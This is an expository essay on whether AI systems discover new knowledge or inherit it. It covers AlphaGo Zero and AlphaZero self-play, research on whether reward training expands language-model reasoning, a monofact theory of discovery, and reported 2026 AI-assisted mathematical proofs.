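Copying and merging pass on knowledge that some model already has, but a program can also gain knowledge by trying things and seeing what works. The clearest case is from 2017, when the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Language models are harder to judge because they learn first from human text and then from rewards, so their successes mix what they inherited with what they discovered.

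### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it played both sides of every game. Before each move, a neural network estimated which moves looked promising and who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and usually settled on a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the penalty was:

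penalty = (result − predicted result)² − Σ π × log p

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each possible move, p is the probability the network gave it and π is the probability the search gave it after looking ahead. The second part has the same form as a language model's penalty in pretraining. But a language model is trained to match the word a person wrote, while AlphaGo Zero was trained to match the probabilities from its own search.

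After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against a similar program that had used human games.

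AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. It found five common sequences that professionals play in the corners, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned about territory, influence and keeping the initiative. It learned ladders, a type of chase that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

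In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is true of its strategy, but people invented the game and designed the search. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well because a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won, whereas nobody could discover in this way that moray eels are dangerous to eat in pregnancy.

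### Chess concepts, and teaching them to people

DeepMind used the same method for AlphaZero, which also plays chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for human concepts with the help of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They tried to calculate each concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal numbers with a simple formula, and this worked at least partly for many concepts. AlphaZero first learned roughly the conventional values of the pieces, and later the importance of mobility and king safety.

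AlphaZero cannot have inherited these concepts, since it never saw a human game. People and AlphaZero presumably both found them because they help a player win. Huh and colleagues expect this kind of convergence between models of the same world, though chess is a very limited one. The method can find only concepts that researchers already know to look for, and it does not show that the network uses them. Much of what McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers remains unexplained.

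AlphaZero's opening moves became less varied during training, while those in recorded human games became more varied over time. White has 20 possible first moves, and AlphaZero began by treating them about equally, an uncertainty of log₂(20) ≈ 4.32 bits. By the end of training this had fallen to 2.86 bits. In human games the figure was only 0.33 bits before 1800, because early players nearly always advanced the king's pawn two squares, and it rose to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century. Those early players may have been following an inherited custom, but McGrath and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The records mostly cover fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's training includes its games as a beginner.

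AlphaZero also developed something like customs of its own, which shows that arbitrary conventions can arise without anyone to copy. Experts consider two of Black's replies to the Ruy Lopez opening about equally good. AlphaZero preferred one in two training runs and the other in two more, each time giving the preferred reply a probability of 86 to 93 percent.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to pass knowledge from AlphaZero to people. They looked for patterns in the network that distinguished the plans AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero improve, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Machines, like people, evidently need much less practice when they have a teacher. The earlier version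 learned quickly from a small set of examples, but would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach the same level.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. With so few participants and no comparison group, some of the improvement could be due to easier puzzles or a general habit of looking for strange moves.

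In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back. In one continuation, that weakness later justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players know these ideas separately, but combining them this way goes against the usual advice. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain concepts with certain positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. In Ngo's terms, AlphaZero shared many human concepts but organised them into different frames.

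### Whether rewards add knowledge to a language model

Training with rewards raises a language model's scores, but the model may only be doing more reliably what it could already do now and then. To find out, researchers give the model from before this training many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If a fraction p of its attempts at a problem succeed:

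chance of solving it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92 percent. A test with a single attempt would usually miss this ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with rewards did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than the reward-trained version.

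Training can raise a model's average success while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 percent of its attempts and another in 1 percent. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from about 96 to 50 percent.

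A model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set, the original model solved 25 such problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. It also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the reward-trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that rewards mostly select from reasoning the original model already had. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model enabled a student model to solve more problems in these tests, because the student inherited new methods from its teacher.

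But selecting good reasoning is also a form of learning. A model that reaches the right answer once in a hundred attempts, and cannot identify the correct attempt, does not know the answer in the usual sense. The reward identifies it by testing the answer, which provides information that the training text did not. The model may inherit a method from people and learn from experience when to use it.

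Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025. They used a method called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found. One likely reason for the difference is that human text contains a great deal of mathematics but little about unusual puzzles, so the model had more to learn from rewards on the puzzles. Before ProRL, the model had already learned from a larger model's written reasoning.

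Standard training has difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and gets eight attempts per round, the chance that at least one earns a reward is 1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8 percent. In the other rounds all eight attempts fail, so methods that learn by comparing the rewards of different attempts learn nothing. A curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones, can raise the chance of success before the model reaches the hardest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond its original limits.

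In long tasks it becomes hard to separate selecting old abilities from adding new ones. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the original model picks a correct next step half the time. Training with rewards then raises this to 95 percent:

before training: 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

after training: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent

The original model could have taken each of these steps, but it would almost never have found the proof. The tests by Yue and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show that much stronger systems can find only what their base models would have found.

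### Facts that appear only once

Training can reward a model only for ideas it produces. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that the number of discoveries a model can make depends on how many "monofacts" (facts that appear exactly once) are in its training data.

Their argument starts from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a naturalist records 100 animals on an island, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. If every species had turned up many times, there would probably be few left to find. Monofacts, which are facts that appear only once in a body of data, likewise suggest how much the data has left out.

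In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to explain why language models produce made-up facts. If a model's probabilities match how often statements of each kind occur, it has to give some probability to statements absent from its training data. For arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, nearly all of these statements are false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a discovery is also a statement the model has never seen. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If the frontier statements a model produces are true with an average probability of γ, then:

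expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

The model produces one false statement for each discovery when γ is 0.5, and nine when γ is 0.1. A model could improve this ratio by making only safe conjectures, but its discoveries would then be less surprising.

The theory also sets a ceiling on discovery. In words, the expected share of a model's statements that are discoveries is at most β, the highest plausibility on the frontier, times the sum of the monofact rate, the model's calibration error and a margin for chance:

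discovery share ≤ β × (μ + ε + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

The monofact rate μ is the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents N. The calibration error ε measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones, and the ceiling holds with probability 1 − δ. If β = 0.2, μ = 0.3, ε = 0.05, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.035, so discoveries can make up at most 0.2 × 0.385 ≈ 7.7 percent of the output. With no monofacts, the ceiling would be about 1.7 percent. Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive a minimum, which rises with the monofact rate but is lower for a model that guesses implausible statements.

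The experiments tested the theory by varying the share of monofacts in the training data from 0 to 100 percent. In materials science, two open models learned to propose a chemical formula for a material with specified properties, and a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. The training materials came from a 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials had been added to it by September 2025. In genomics, the models had to propose one change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would give it a specified activity in three types of human cell.

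Discoveries rose steadily with the share of monofacts in both fields and for both models. More reasoning time increased discoveries overall but did not change this pattern. On unseen materials from the same database version as the training data, false proposals rose too, as the theory predicts. The pattern disappeared when the researchers trained a model on the same examples three or five times, which made its probabilities less accurate. When they added DNA examples to the materials data, discoveries of materials generally rose with the share of monofacts among the DNA examples. A model trained on DNA alone showed no such pattern and found far fewer materials.

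To check whether monofacts were simply a sign of more varied data, Uzunoglu and colleagues built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still rose with the share of monofacts. But this control also changes how often combinations are repeated. With no monofacts, every combination appears twice. With 40 percent, 4,000 combinations appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. The improvement could therefore come partly from repeating some combinations more often.

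These discoveries are also limited, because the model had to match an answer that researchers had already recorded, and the prompt supplied the elements and the desired properties. The experiments show that rare facts help a model fill gaps within an existing frame, but they don't show that rare facts help it form a new one. They are still another reason to worry about early model collapse, which removes rare facts first.

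The theory counts everything a model produces, before anyone checks it. If a reliable test can reject the false statements, producing nine falsehoods for every discovery only means that more statements have to be generated and checked. Mathematics has such a test, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

### The proofs of 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes six months of rapid progress in mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about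 how prime numbers are distributed.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had planned to combine two quite different ideas, one of them new, that appeared together in a simpler "toy" problem. He guided the work to a setting that resembled the toy problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he credits both himself and Claude with important ideas.

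The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. For example, x² is zero twice at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it is zero ten times at each point a mathematician wants to count, there are at most ten such points.

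Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude looked for one in theta lifts, an established way of turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining √X theta lifts together to study the primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would need a chain of a thousand. Alpöge thinks this suggestion is the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians. It looks like the kind of explanatory guess that Zahavy thought language models could not make. But Alpöge adds that in hindsight the chain could hardly have been any other length, so a model might instead have inferred the length from the scale of the problem.

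The proof therefore inherited its question, Stepanov's strategy and the theory of theta lifts, but combined them in a new way. Some of what it inherited may have come from another AI system, because Alpöge's timeline begins with a related announcement by OpenAI on October 6. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026, but in the attempt it found a different result, which Anthropic presented as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

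Readers can easily overlook that a model's proof draws on earlier human work, because a proof that omits its sources looks more original than it is. Pretraining does not reliably preserve the link between an idea and the paper it came from, which a mathematician can usually remember. A proof checker cannot identify where an idea came from either, because it only verifies that each step follows.

### How much human discoverers inherit

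Human mathematicians depend on their predecessors too. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional shapes, in papers posted in 2002 and 2003. He used Ricci flow, a method Richard Hamilton had developed over two decades. Perelman later declined a million-dollar prize, partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own.

In a similar case from 2026, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster obtained a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes fluid equations than OpenAI's. Their work with AI on related equations had started from an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been exploring for several years. Reliance on earlier work therefore does not distinguish machine discoveries from human ones.

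One difference is who chooses the problem. People had posed all of these problems and agreed that they mattered, in some cases more than a century earlier. The AI systems received clearly stated goals and a reliable way to tell whether they had succeeded, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Perelman also worked on a famous problem, but Hamilton had to decide that Ricci flow was worth years of effort before anybody knew whether it would lead to a proof.

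If a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis is right, mathematicians may soon be able to compare directly what a person and a model each took from earlier mathematics and what each had to invent. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote the proof, which is more than 900 pages long, without help from AI. He says it still has problems, and mathematicians are working through it.

### New frames or existing ones

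A new frame can consist entirely of inherited ideas, but it has to change how people approach other problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth, and both knew how farmers breed animals. Their theory gave biologists a new way to interpret fossils, flowers and islands.

By that standard, AlphaZero is one of the better examples. It developed its plans without human examples, and some of the world's best chess players found them unnatural but could partly learn them. But Schut and colleagues describe these plans mostly as new combinations of known ideas, and the plans apply only to chess.

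The mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. From Alpöge's description, the proof looks more like a new connection. It's too early to rule out a new type of mathematics, because Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for mathematicians to tell whether it contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

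The original version of the AI proof has 17 million lines of code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it almost unreadable and says it would be about 60,000 pages long as a written paper. Alpöge expects others to simplify it enormously.

A shorter proof would be easier to learn from, but mathematicians would still have to work out which of its steps matter. A computer can certify that chains of theta lifts serve the same function as multiplicity in this proof, but the chains will become part of a new frame only if mathematicians, or other models, begin to see unrelated problems in the same way.
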